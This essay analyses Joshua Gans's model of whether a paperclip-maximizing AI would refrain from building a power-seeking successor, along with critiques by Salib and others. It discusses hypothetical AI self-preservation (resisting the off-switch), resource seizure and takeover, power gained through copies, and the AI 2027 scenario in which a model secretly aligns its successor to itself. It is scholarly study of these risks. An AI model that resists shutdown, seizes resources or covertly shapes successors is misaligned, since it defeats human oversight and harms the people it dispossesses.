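# Gans's self-regulating AGI: does a paperclip maximizer face its own control problem?

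## What is the paperclip worry, and how did Gans answer it?

A paperclip maximizer is an imagined artificial intelligence (AI) whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Philosophers use the example to show how a machine with a trivial task could end up taking everything that people own. The economist Joshua Gans, of the University of Toronto, gave a reason to doubt the story in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). A newly built paperclip AI has no means of taking things from anyone, so Gans argues that it would have to switch on a second AI that specialises in gaining power. But if people cannot control an AI more powerful than they are, the paperclip AI cannot control one either. The second AI would take the paperclip AI's resources along with everybody else's, leaving it nothing to make paperclips from. A paperclip AI clever enough to foresee this would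 not build the second AI.

Gans posted *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* to the preprint server arXiv in November 2017. The US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) circulated it as a working paper in February 2018, and that June Gans wrote a column for general readers, *AI and the paperclip problem*, on the economics site VoxEU. *AI & Society* did not publish the paper until 2026, in volume 41(4), pages 3057-3066.

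### Bostrom's thought experiment

The paperclip maximizer comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who mentioned it briefly, twice, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). The paper is about superintelligence, which he defined as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Bostrom warned against assuming that such a mind would share human motivations, and gave paperclip-making as an example of a goal it could have, however arbitrary that goal looks to us. Later in the paper, he described how a well-meaning team of programmers might make a big mistake in designing the goal system, leading the machine to turn first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

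Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* moved the example into a factory, where an AI manages production. In Gans's fuller retelling in the VoxEU column, an engineer switches on an AI to make paperclips and gives it the ability to learn. It finds ways to turn more and more materials into paperclips, and it is ingenious enough to take resources that people are using for other things. When people try to stop it, the AI treats them as a threat, because it can't make paperclips if it is switched off. It is much smarter than they are, so it probably wins.

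The worry rests on two general claims that Bostrom (2012) stated in *The Superintelligent Will*. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent values for its own sake. Being highly intelligent would therefore not by itself make an AI give up the goal of making paperclips. The second, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them whatever their final goals are. One such intermediate goal is staying in existence, since an agent that still exists can keep working towards its final goal.

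Resources are another. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro illustrated this in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) with a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and it could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors. Unless something else restrains it, it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks.

The intermediate goal that matters most for Gans is keeping one's final goal unchanged. Bostrom presented this as good news in 2003. He argued that an AI that starts out friendly will not deliberately rid itself of its friendliness, just as a true friend does not set out to become someone who wants to hurt you. But the same reasoning gives a paperclip AI a reason to resist correction, and to be careful about building anything that might care about something other than paperclips. Omohundro came close to the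 second point when he considered an AI that runs many copies of itself. He wrote that each copy would usually still protect itself, because it would be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

Philosophers dispute how far any of this predicts the behaviour of real systems. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, grants that power helps with many goals and denies that catastrophe follows. Money would help Thorstad with many things too, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe needs agents that would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and Thorstad finds that the leading arguments do not establish this. He also doubts that anyone would end up with a machine so single-minded. He asked the language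 model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused, for sensible moral reasons. (A chatbot's answer about an imaginary case is thin evidence of what a far more capable agent would do with a real opportunity.)

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He asks whether a rational agent with randomly chosen final goals would probably seek power. He concludes that the idea has some truth, but that often nobody can rank the agent's options by power without knowing its goals. The prediction is firmer for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

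Neither of these criticisms defeats the paperclip example, largely because of how it is set up. The AI has only one goal, so it has no scruples like Thorstad's about the bank, and in the story it can gain the near-absolute power that makes Tarsney's prediction firmer. Thorstad questions whether such an AI would ever exist, but Gans does not pursue that. He grants that it could exist and that power would be useful to it, and asks whether it could safely use the means of getting that power.

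He also grants that a more modest order might not help. Suppose the engineer asks for only one million paperclips. Bostrom argued in 2014 that the AI might still consume everything, because a careful reasoner is never completely certain that it has finished. It may have miscounted. Suppose it is 99.9999 per cent sure that it has made a million. It has no other goal to spend resources on, so any step that raises that probability is an improvement, however much it harms everyone else. The AI can make spares if the order was for at least a million, or keep counting and build more computers to count with if the order was for exactly a million.

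*Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, describes the same problem with an order for ten paperclips. It mentions some possible solutions, including giving the AI a short time horizon so that it gains less from long-term building projects. That seems right as far as it goes, because an AI with a limit only on the number of paperclips has unlimited time to check its work, and adding a deadline would remove much of that time. Gans does not rely on any such solution, and his paperclip AI can be as insatiable as Bostrom's.

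### The control problem as an economist sees it

Bostrom uses "the control problem" to mean the general difficulty of making sure that a superintelligence will not harm the interests of the people who build it. The builders can try to limit what it can do or shape what it wants, but they have to succeed before it becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it can outwit them.

Economists have long studied principal-agent problems, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose goals are different, as shareholders rely on a manager. Gans, like others before him, treats the control problem as a case in which the agent is superintelligent. He calls whoever switches an AI on the "initial agent", but in economists' terms that party is the principal and the AI is the agent.

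The principal's usual remedies are to pay the agent by results, check the work, write penalties into the contract, or dismiss the agent. Gans thinks these are imperfect even among people, in theory and in practice, and cannot eliminate large-scale risks. For the paperclip AI, payment by results requires describing a good result, and Gans assumes that a person cannot write down everything they care about in a form that would serve as a machine's reward. Dismissal requires the agent to leave when told to. Dismissing an AI means switching it off, and an AI that must stay on to make paperclips has a reason to get the off-switch out of human hands.

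The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identified an exception in 2017. They showed that an AI might choose to leave people in charge of the switch if its interests mirrored theirs and it understood that they sometimes knew something it did not. Gans responds that such an AI poses no control problem in the first place, since its interests do not conflict with anyone's. When a powerful agent's interests do conflict with others', he thinks the only way to prevent harm is to remove its agency altogether, which in practice means never switching it on.

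The economist Robin Hanson is less pessimistic. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, he finds it plausible that losses from agency failures grow roughly in proportion to how much people do through their agents. If people do twice as much through agents, their gains and losses both roughly double. People would then lose more to more capable AIs but still end up better off, and an apocalypse would be a far bigger failure than proportional growth would produce.

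Much of this disagreement is about whether an agent can take what it wants by force. A dishonest manager still answers to the courts and cannot seize the shareholders' houses. Hanson's scaling looks reasonable as long as some restraint of that kind remains. Gans is interested in the case where it does not, so he formally models an economy without courts or contracts, where the strong take from the weak.

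### A Terminator with an off-switch

Gans put the argument in everyday terms in a November 2017 post on the blog Digitopoly, *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?* He assumes that nobody can control a superintelligent AI once it is running, and that someone will switch one on anyway. If both are true, people are safe only if the AI itself chooses not to destroy them, even though its only goal is to make more paperclips.

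The AI needs two abilities to cause the apocalypse. It must be able to make paperclips out of practically anything, whereas current technology needs suitable metals. It must also be able to take those materials from the people who have them, which requires what Gans calls "Terminator like powers". The usual story assumes that the AI will improve itself until it has both abilities. Gans asks what happens to the paperclip goal during that self-improvement.

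The best Terminator may be a separate AI, which the paperclip AI switches on while keeping control of its off-switch. The paperclip AI then faces the engineer's original problem, because its creation could gain power, might be more intelligent than its maker, and could see the holder of the off-switch as a threat. Alternatively, the paperclip AI might develop Terminator abilities in itself. It would then risk changing its own goals without noticing and no longer caring about paperclips.

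The argument is much stronger for the separate Terminator than for self-alteration. If no one can solve the control problem, it follows fairly directly that an AI would have trouble with a separate Terminator. Self-alteration is dangerous only if an AI cannot check its own rewriting well enough, and Gans gives that possibility a single sentence. In the formal paper, he deals with it by assuming that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with targeted goals.

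Gans also argues in the post that the paperclip story assumes that humans cannot overcome the control problem and that the AI can, and that the AI must be "100 percent certain" of this. Otherwise, it will worry that the wrong kind of self-improvement will lead to its doom. He does not explain why any doubt should be enough to stop it. In his VoxEU column, he writes more mildly that creating a more powerful AI "would surely seem too risky". A post on the forum LessWrong with the same title as the column, *AI and the paperclip problem*, quotes that passage and objects that an AI that values only paperclips would accept the risk for a large enough gain.

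### How much Gans claims

The blog post is the most optimistic version. Gans wrote that if superintelligent AIs cannot control themselves, that "should actually give us comfort", though he also called the argument preliminary. The column says that a paperclip apocalypse is less likely than non-economists believe, but warns that people who build AIs to acquire power may be the greater threat. The argument does not cover these people, because they can switch on a power-seeking AI directly, without waiting for a paperclip AI to do it.

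In the paper, Gans says his approach "dramatically limits the scope" for an AI to destroy humanity but cannot rule it out. He describes the result as a set of conditions that would give some assurance if true, and says he is not calling for complacency. In a later paper, *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?*, Gans (2025) presumes that the risks from artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as broadly capable as a person) are real. He asks whether funders who care about safety more than profit could minimise the harm from unrestricted products that for-profit firms might release, and concludes that they could not.

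Gans also notes in the 2017 paper that his reassuring conclusion depends on whether an AI that reprograms itself can commit the AI it becomes to its original goal. He says he cannot answer this and that AI researchers and philosophers should work on it.

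## How does Gans's model reach its conclusion?

Gans begins with a paperclip AI that can buy power for itself, and works out under what conditions it would end up with everything. He then adds the second AI. The assumptions, propositions and proofs that follow come from his February 2018 version, which he may have revised for the journal in 2026.

### The jungle economy

*Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) models an economy in which everyone is ranked by strength and a stronger person can take anything a weaker one has. Most economic models instead start with who owns what and let people trade. Strength in the jungle can be physical, but it can also be charm, persuasiveness, or the seniority that gets someone the best space in the office car park.

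A jungle equilibrium is an allocation of goods in which no one can gain by taking from anyone weaker. You can find one by letting the strongest person choose first, then the next strongest from what remains, and so on. If three people choose among three houses and each can live in only one, the strongest gets their favourite and the weakest gets whichever house the other two left. If they had to buy the houses with gold instead, the richest would likewise get their favourite.

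The parallel with markets was partly a joke about economists. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that under standard assumptions the jungle is efficient, meaning that no other allocation would make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. Economists like to cite the equivalent theorem about markets in praise of markets. Rubinstein added that he was obviously not recommending the jungle.

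Gans adopts the order of strength and two simplifications that go with it. First, taking from a weaker party uses up no resources, as if the weaker party always saw that a fight was hopeless and gave in. Second, people cannot form coalitions, so even a million weak people cannot make themselves safer by joining together.

Piccione and Rubinstein also limited how much each person could consume. They noted that without a limit, the strongest person would get everything and the model would be uninteresting. A paperclip maximizer has no such limit, so Gans wants to study the case they avoided.

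Gans uses an extended version of the model from *Pareto efficiency in the jungle* (Houba, Luttens and Weikard, 2017), where people start out with holdings and can take from several weaker people at once. The paper uses shoes to illustrate the difference between robbing one person and robbing several. Suppose a strong person cares only about complete pairs, and one weak neighbour owns a left shoe while another owns a right shoe. The strong person gains nothing by robbing only one of them, but gets a pair by robbing both.

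Gans's economy has a continuum of people, whose strength s runs from 0 for the weakest to 1 for the strongest. A person of strength s starts with f(s) units of a single resource, and one AI starts with none. Proposition 1 is that if the AI is stronger than everybody and could still use the last unit of resources in the economy, the only equilibrium is the one in which it has everything. Gans omits the proof as trivial. If people held anything, the AI would gain by taking all of it, and nobody could take it back.

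That is the paperclip apocalypse, but it assumes an AI that is already unbeatable and able to use anything. Gans next asks how an AI could reach that point.

Gans first considers technology. An AI that could work only with metal would have no use for most of what people own, however strong it was. Gans supposes that the AI can spend θ units of resources on research, which lets it extract r(θ) units in total, with diminishing returns. It keeps r(θ) − θ, so it continues the research until spending one more unit would bring in only one more. If r(θ) were 4√θ, for instance, it would spend 4, extract 8 and keep 4. In an economy with only 6 units, it would stop after spending 2.25, because it could then extract all 6.

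### Buying power

Gans gives a newly activated AI a strength of 0, which means it can't protect its own resources. It can raise its strength to y by using c(y) resources to develop better ways of acquiring more, from clever trading to violence. Reaching a higher strength never takes fewer resources, and each equal increase takes at least as many as the one before.

The AI doesn't value strength for its own sake. But at strength y it can take everything that weaker people hold, which is the total of f(s) from 0 up to y. It therefore chooses y to maximise

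∫₀ʸ f(s) ds − c(y),

or what it takes minus what it spent on being able to take it.

Suppose that everyone has the same holdings, f(s) = 2. The whole economy then contains 2 units, and an AI that can overpower the weaker half of the population gets 1. Suppose also that building strength takes fairly few resources, with c(s) = s²/2. Extra strength then uses resources at a rate of s per unit of strength, which is never more than 1, and brings them in at a rate of 2. So the AI increases its strength all the way to y = 1. It takes 2 units, having used 0.5 to build its strength, and has 1.5 left for making paperclips.

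If strength requires four times as many resources, so that c(s) = 2s², adding strength uses 4s units of resources per unit of strength. This equals the gain of 2 when s is 0.5, so the AI stops there. It spends 0.5 units to take 1 and keeps 0.5. Going to s = 1 would use 2 units to take 2, leaving nothing for paperclips. Even without scruples, the AI leaves the stronger half of the population alone because gaining the strength to rob them would use more resources than it could take from them.

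Proposition 2 gives two conditions, either of which is enough to send the AI to the top:

- (i) Holdings never rise faster than the marginal cost of strength, f′(s) ≤ c″(s), and the strongest person owns more than it costs to overpower them at the margin, f(1) > c′(1).
- (ii) At every level of strength, the next person owns more than it costs to overpower them at the margin, f(s) > c′(s).

Only condition (ii) matters, because (i) implies it. Under (i), the difference f(s) − c′(s) can only shrink or stay level as s rises. If it is still positive at the top, it must have been positive all the way up, which is condition (ii). Even (ii) is stronger than necessary, because an AI with enough resources would push through a band of poor, well-defended people to reach enough rich ones above them.

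The AI starts with no resources, so it has to use what it has taken from weaker people for each later step. Gans infers that the first step must require no resources, c(0) = 0. If it required even 0.1, the AI would never start. He remarks that philosophers usually suppose the AI gets its first resources by persuading people or trading services with them.

Gans doesn't try to answer the empirical question of whether gaining power in the real world takes few resources or many. He doesn't need to, because his main result is supposed to hold even if it takes few.

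### Bringing in a second AI

Up to this point the AI has acquired strength for itself, but Gans now adds two assumptions that change this. A1 is that an AI can improve itself only by employing one or more other AIs with targeted goals. A2 is that gaining power requires power-accumulation capabilities. Together they mean that a paperclip AI that seeks power has to build a specialist to get it, which Gans calls a power-accumulation AI.

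He starts from the mathematician I. J. Good's suggestion in 1966 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design even better machines. If self-improvement means building a better machine, the improved AI might be a separate one. Gans supports A1 by pointing to the benefits of dividing up mental work, an idea he traces to Charles Babbage in 1832. A specialist should do a job better and improve faster than a paperclip-maker doing it on the side. (That is a reason to think specialists are the best route to power, while A1 makes them the only one.)

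The offspring AI could also be a research AI, which finds better ways to turn resources into paperclips but cannot take resources from anyone. Gans's example is an AI that converts wood products into metal suitable for paperclips. An AI that tears down buildings for their metal would be a power-accumulation AI.

He then defines a control problem. Whoever switches on an AI has one if three things are true:

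1. The AI's interests differ from theirs.
2. The AI wants more resources than they and everyone no stronger than them hold between them.
3. The AI is stronger than they are.

Suppose again that everyone holds 2 units, and that someone of strength 0.3 is about to switch on an AI. That person and everyone weaker hold 0.6 units in total. There is a control problem if the AI has different interests from its maker, wants more than 0.6 units and has a strength above 0.3. Gans says that the maker will then lose everything. This isn't strictly true of an AI that wants only 0.7 units, because it might get them from other people, but an AI that always wants more would take its maker's units too.

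A paperclip AI of strength 0 fails the third test because it is no stronger than the person who switched it on. It is not yet a control problem and becomes one only if it gains power. Proposition 3 is that the AI won't gain power. Under A1 and A2, no AI will switch on a power-accumulation AI unless it is one itself.

The proof works backwards from what the offspring would do if switched on. The offspring is a power-accumulation AI, whose only goal is to have more power, so it would spend all its resources on getting more. It would give none to the paperclip AI, which is weaker and couldn't take any. The paperclip AI would therefore make no paperclips if it switched the offspring on, and a positive number if it didn't. Being superintelligent, it foresees this and leaves the offspring off.

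The offspring does not need to conquer the world to threaten its maker. Suppose that strength takes so many resources to gain, with c(s) = 8s², that even an AI that devotes everything to it reaches only 0.25. Its maker, at strength 0, is still vulnerable to it, although three quarters of the population are safe. Gans adds that if power takes few enough resources to satisfy Proposition 2, an initial agent of any strength would face the same problem.

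A research AI is different because it has no power. Its goal may differ from the paperclip AI's, and it may want plenty of resources, but the paperclip AI can refuse to hand them over. The research AI could switch on a power-accumulation AI of its own, but Gans applies Proposition 3 again to conclude that it would refrain, because it too would lose its resources. The paperclip AI can therefore keep improving its technology without any AI in the chain gaining power.

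### Where the conflict of interest comes from

For an initial agent of strength 0, two of the three conditions for a control problem are met almost automatically. The people no stronger than it have negligible resources, so any appetite for resources is large enough, and any positive strength exceeds 0. The control problem therefore depends mainly on the third condition, a conflict of interest, which Gans ensures by assuming that the offspring wants only power.

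The paperclip maximizer could instead build an offspring that wants paperclips, or one that wants to hand over what it acquires. Gans replies later in the paper that even the second kind might keep accumulating power in case it needed more, but the proof of Proposition 3 does not include this argument.

Gans's proof also covers the case where the offspring must hand over every resource it doesn't use to gain power. Gans says the paperclip AI would still get nothing, but that requires the offspring to spend everything on power. In the earlier example, where everyone holds 2 units and c(s) = s²/2, the offspring reaches strength 1 by spending 0.5 of the 2 units it has taken, and then has nobody left to overpower. If it stops there, it must hand over the remaining 1.5 units. That is what the paperclip AI would have kept if it could have bought the power itself, so switching the offspring on was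 a good decision.

The paperclip AI gets nothing only if the offspring keeps adding strength it has no use for until it reaches a strength of 2, which takes 2 units. An AI told to maximise its power might do that, but a careful designer would not give it that goal, and the designer here is superintelligent. The proof therefore rules out one very badly designed offspring, but shows much less about the ones a paperclip AI would be likely to consider.

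### What does the paperclip AI have to lose?

There is a second gap, in the other half of the comparison. The paperclip AI refuses to switch on the offspring because it expects to make "a positive number" of paperclips without it. It is hard to see where in the model those paperclips come from. (This is an analysis of Gans's definitions, not a published finding.)

The AI starts with no resources and a strength of 0, so practically everyone is stronger. In a jungle equilibrium, anyone stronger who would gain from having more takes whatever the AI holds. If people want more than they have, they soon take any wire the AI gets. It then makes no paperclips whatever it decides about the offspring, so it has no reason to decide against it.

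Gans needs some limit on how much people take as well. Without one, the strongest person would have taken everything long before the AI arrived, and there would be no spread of holdings f(s) for the AI to move up through. The limit could be that people already have all they want. That would work in Piccione and Rubinstein's economy, where consumption is limited and the weakest get what the others leave. But Gans doesn't mention a limit on consumption, and he assumes that people hold all the resources between them when the AI chooses its power.

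Giving the paperclip AI some strength doesn't solve the problem. With a strength of 0.3, it would be safe from weaker people but vulnerable to everyone else. It is safe from everybody only at maximum strength, and then it doesn't need a power-accumulation AI.

In his conclusion, Gans writes that if AIs stay powerless, they will get all their resources through voluntary trade, and property rights might protect them more than getting around those rights would benefit them. This is sensible, but it describes a different economy from the one in his model, which has no trade or property rights. It is also hard to reconcile with his earlier decision to count innovative trading as a way of gaining power.

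Houba and colleagues find a small role for gifts and trade in the jungle. In one of their examples, a strong agent has more of a good than it can use and could give the surplus to a weaker agent who would benefit. In another, the strong agent is indifferent between two goods, so a swap would help the weaker agent without hurting the strong one. Houba and colleagues leave open whether the strong agent would make the gift or the swap. It gains nothing from either, so a paperclip AI that depended on such transfers would not make many paperclips.

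It might do better by selling its work, since a skill looks harder to seize than a roll of wire. In his closing comments to the 2007 article, Rubinstein rejected the idea that labour is a special case because of the long history of slavery.

The gap can probably be repaired. The engineer wants paperclips, so the engineer could supply the wire, and the courts could stop other people from stealing it. The paperclip AI would then have something to lose. But this requires laws that can restrain every person but not the offspring. That might well be the case in a world with a superintelligent AI, but it is an extra assumption, and Proposition 3 does not follow from A1 and A2 without it or something similar.

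## Could a paperclip AI gain power without creating a rival?

Suppose the engineer keeps the paperclip AI supplied with wire and the courts protect it, so that it does have something to lose. Gans's conclusion then depends on the claim that the AI cannot gain power without switching on a specialist, which A1 and A2 together amount to, and the claim that the specialist would have a different goal from its maker. If either is false, the paperclip AI may have a safe way to gain power.

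Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, has engaged more closely with Gans than any other critic. He largely agrees with Gans and shares his view that AIs would fear more powerful AIs. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Salib calls Gans's paper excellent but objects that it relies on two strong assumptions: that an AI could improve itself only by creating narrower models specialised in gaining power, and that it could not solve the alignment problem (getting an AI to share its maker's goals). A1 is slightly weaker than the first assumption, since it also allows research AIs. Salib considers both assumptions highly debatable, citing a 2017 year-end review of AI safety papers, and suggests that this may be why Gans's paper did not start a debate.

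### Copying the goal

Even if the paperclip AI needs specialists, they can have different skills without having different goals. It could build one AI that is good at mining and another that is good at fighting, and make both of them want as many paperclips as possible. People can't do the equivalent, because they can't write down everything they care about. A paperclip AI's goal might take up a few lines of code. (It would still have to find those lines and separate them from the rest of the program.)

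By Gans's definition, there is no control problem if the maker and the offspring have the same interests. In his conclusion, he describes the problem as one that AIs face when they activate an AI "with a different goal from themselves".

Gans replies to a version of this objection in which the offspring's goal is to gain power, take resources and hand them over to the paperclip AI, perhaps along with the technology that made it powerful. The offspring would then have no purpose left and ought to stop. Gans thinks it would hesitate, much as Bostrom's AI keeps checking whether it has made a million paperclips. The offspring won't switch itself off if it sees any chance that its maker will need it again, because it couldn't undo that. If it thinks it might need more power, it will keep accumulating power with resources that its maker would rather turn into paperclips. This creates a conflict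 of interest between the paperclip AI and its more powerful offspring.

This worry is reasonable for an AI whose only job is to fetch things, but much less so for an offspring that wants paperclips for their own sake. Such an offspring would end up with fewer paperclips if it wasted resources on power, so it would stop accumulating power at about the point where its maker would have.

Even with the fetching AI, the reply shows only that some resources would go to waste. Take the earlier example in which everyone holds 2 units and reaching full strength uses 0.5. An offspring that has taken everything has 1.5 units left. Suppose it anxiously spends two thirds of that on power it will never use and hands over the rest. The paperclip AI gets 0.5 units. If the engineer was supplying it with 0.1, it is five times better off, and it would have been right to refuse only if the offspring was going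 to waste more than 1.4 of the 1.5 units. (The figures are an illustration, not Gans's.)

### Whose paperclips?

Salib raises a different problem, which arises if the AI's goal counts only the paperclips it makes itself. An offspring with an exact copy of that goal would count only its own paperclips, so it would gain by getting rid of its maker, which competes with it for wire. Salib thinks most goals would be self-centred in this way because of how developers train AIs. Rewarding an AI for every paperclip made anywhere in the world would not teach it much, since its own efforts would hardly affect the score. He accepts that two AIs would have perfectly matching goals if each got credit for all the paperclips in the universe.

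An AI that could read its own goal could fix this by editing the copy, so that the offspring counted its maker's paperclips instead of its own. But Salib doubts that an AI could read its own goal. Developers choose a scoring rule, called an objective function, and the AI learns to do whatever scores well. It may end up pursuing a goal that was only correlated with a high score, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

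Salib describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open locked chests in a virtual world. Opening a chest used up a key, and the AI earned rewards only for opening chests. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key helped the AI earn more rewards. The researchers then put the AI in a world with twice as many keys as chests. It still collected all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

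A paperclip AI could learn to value bending metal into paperclip shapes. If it used its own objective function to train a more capable successor, the successor might discover that casting paperclips is faster than bending them, and come to value casting. The paperclip AI would consider that a disaster, even though its engineer would consider it a success. To pass on its preference for bending, the AI would first have to find that preference among the billions of numbers that make up its network. Human researchers have the same trouble understanding the networks they train, so Salib concludes that aligning a successor is about as hard for an AI as it is for us.

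Salib's argument is better than the one about the anxious offspring, but it applies much more to the AIs that developers now train than to a true paperclip maximizer. Bostrom and Gans imagined an AI with a single explicit goal, which looks easy to copy, whereas the AIs now being trained have goals that nobody wrote down.

### Do models already pass on preferences?

Some evidence suggests that a trained model can pass on a preference without understanding its own network. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a language model to be obsessed with an animal, such as cats, and asked it to continue sequences of numbers like "845, 778, 982". They then trained a second model, the student, on the numbers, which contained no reference to the animal. The student sometimes picked up the obsession, an effect the researchers called subliminal learning. In one test with a small version of OpenAI's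 GPT-4.1, the student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before training.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) quotes a student that did more than name the animal, answering, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Other researchers have since found it in Google's Gemma-3-4B.

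These results are weak evidence against the idea that an AI must be able to interpret its goals before it can pass them on. But a paperclip AI would need a reliable way of giving its main goal to a much more capable AI, and these students only sometimes acquired a preference for an animal. Cloud and colleagues also found that the effect generally disappeared when the two models started from different base models. A big jump in ability usually requires a new base model, so the effect may be missing where the paperclip AI would most need it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that leaves a network's original weights unchanged and adjusts a small addition to them. This explanation covers only open models, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning works.

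*AI 2027*, a scenario published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in 2025, describes an AI that gets much further. A fictional company asks its model Agent-4 to align the next model, Agent-5, with the company's rules. Agent-4 secretly gives Agent-5 the goal of making the world safe for Agent-4 instead. This avoids Salib's problem of the self-centred copy, because Agent-5's goal refers to its maker. Agent-5 is close to the fetching AI that Gans thought would turn into a rival, except that Kokotajlo and colleagues suppose it stays loyal. The scenario is speculative and isn't evidence that an AI could do this.

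### Changing itself instead

A1 also rules out an AI that becomes stronger without creating another AI. Gans defends it by citing the advantages of specialisation, but people learn new skills without becoming someone else, and perhaps an AI could too. It could train on new data or adjust its own weights. It could do this in small steps, testing itself after each one and keeping a backup.

Gans concedes that a lot depends on whether an AI can gain power without creating a rival. He calls an AI "integrated" if it can develop as it learns while holding itself to its original goal. If such AIs are possible, we return to the case where the AI acquires power for itself.

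Salib's argument doesn't depend on A1, because he thinks an AI changing itself is as dangerous as it building a successor. A short forum essay, *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement*, also argues that an agent about as intelligent as a person would realise that an improved version of itself might have different goals.

Salib posted a draft of his paper in May 2023, and readers of a shortened version on the AI Alignment Forum asked why an AI couldn't simply improve itself and undo any mistakes. He replied that if the changes altered the AI's goals, the altered AI would want to keep its new goals and would not want to restore a backup. He thought an AI might see such a change coming and stop in time, but perhaps only if it could interpret its own network.

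That is a good answer to the idea of keeping a backup, but it is less convincing if the AI takes small steps and leaves the old version running to inspect the new one. The old version is safe as long as a slightly better AI can't immediately overpower it. In Gans's jungle it can, because anyone even slightly stronger takes everything. Most real advantages are less decisive, so an AI might have time to check whether its slightly improved self still cared about paperclips. But many small changes could add up to a large one that no single inspection caught.

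The AI might also replace its unreadable network. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book about superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that an AI could work out how to make a much more comprehensible AI that can understand itself. It would still have to find its existing goals in the old network and transfer them to the new design. After that, later improvements should be easier to check.

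Even an AI that understood itself completely might find it hard to trust a successor. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff considered an AI that takes an action only if it can prove, within a fixed system of logic, that the action will achieve its goal. Before building a successor that follows the same policy and uses the same logic, the AI wants to know that the successor's proofs are reliable. It therefore has to prove, for any action the successor might take, that if the logic proves the action achieves the goal, then the action does achieve it.

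By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system of this kind can prove such a statement only if it can already prove that the action achieves the goal. The AI would therefore have to check all of its successor's actions in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a cleverer successor. It could instead give the successor a weaker logic, which it can prove sound using its own stronger one. But that successor would have to give its own successor a still weaker logic, and so on. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered partial solutions but left the general case open.

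The obstacle is serious for an AI that requires proof. But people rely on their own reasoning every day without proving it sound, and a paperclip AI might do the same.

### Copies, chips and tools

Some ways of becoming more powerful barely affect an AI's goals and don't require it to put a new AI in charge. For example, it could run on faster processors, learn more about the world, make copies of itself, or train many narrow AIs to carry out tasks for it.

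petersalib largely accepted the point. He suggested that self-improvement should mean "improvements that could plausibly lead to unplanned changes in the model's goals", and agreed that a modest increase in processor speed probably wouldn't qualify. But he thought that the safer improvements were less likely to transform what an AI can do, and that they were not the ones people usually worry about.

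In the 2024 paper, Salib finds risks even in these methods. A million identical copies might behave as a group in ways that none of them intended, as companies and governments do. If each copy cares only about the metal it bends itself, the copies are also competitors. Better hardware could require the AI to build a semiconductor factory, which people might notice. A very large increase in speed could also change the AI's priorities. Salib compares this to a human brain running as software at enormous speed, which would struggle with the slow physical world and probably become very unlike the original person.

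An AI could reduce some of these risks by, for example, deleting each copy when it finishes its task and forbidding copies from making copies. *Levels of AI Self-Improvement* lists six kinds of improvement, from hardware to changing the goal system, and suggests that an AI may prefer slow, low-level ones because they are more likely to keep its goals stable. An AI that is short of time or under threat may choose a more radical change despite the risk.

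Salib's definition makes his conclusion true almost automatically. If self-improvement means a change that endangers the AI's goals, an AI that wants to protect its goals will be wary of it. But an AI's power endangers people however the AI gets it. The methods that are safer for its goals are not obviously weak, either. Salib warns that if people ran millions of human-level AIs and let them coordinate freely, their combined efforts could amount to superintelligence. An AI that made the copies itself could presumably achieve something similar.

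A paperclip AI might not need to build a stronger successor to gain power. In the forum discussion *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively…*, one participant expects that an AI could seize control of the world sooner than it could build a stronger successor with exactly its own values. Gans excludes this possibility by assuming that every new AI starts with a strength of 0. That assumption seems fair for an AI that has only just learned to make paperclips, but less so for one whose developers have already taught it to write software, persuade people and handle money.

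### Which ability comes first?

Salib thinks an AI's behaviour depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, seeing that an improved AI could threaten it, and aligning an improved AI with its own goals. There are six possible orders.

| Order of abilities | What the AI does | Initial danger rating |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see the risk, align | Improves itself for a while, then pauses until it can align a successor | Moderate |
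| Improve, align, see the risk | Improves itself without stopping | High |
| See the risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| See the risk, align, improve | Waits until it can improve itself safely | Low |
| Align, see the risk, improve | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, see the risk | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

He expects an AI to gain easier abilities first, and thinks that seeing the risk is easiest, improving itself is harder, and aligning a successor is hardest. An AI that can deliberately improve itself must know that it has goals and that a better AI might pursue them differently, which is enough to see the risk. It also needs advanced skill in machine learning. Aligning a successor is harder still, because an aligned, capable AI is only one of many kinds of capable AI that it could build.

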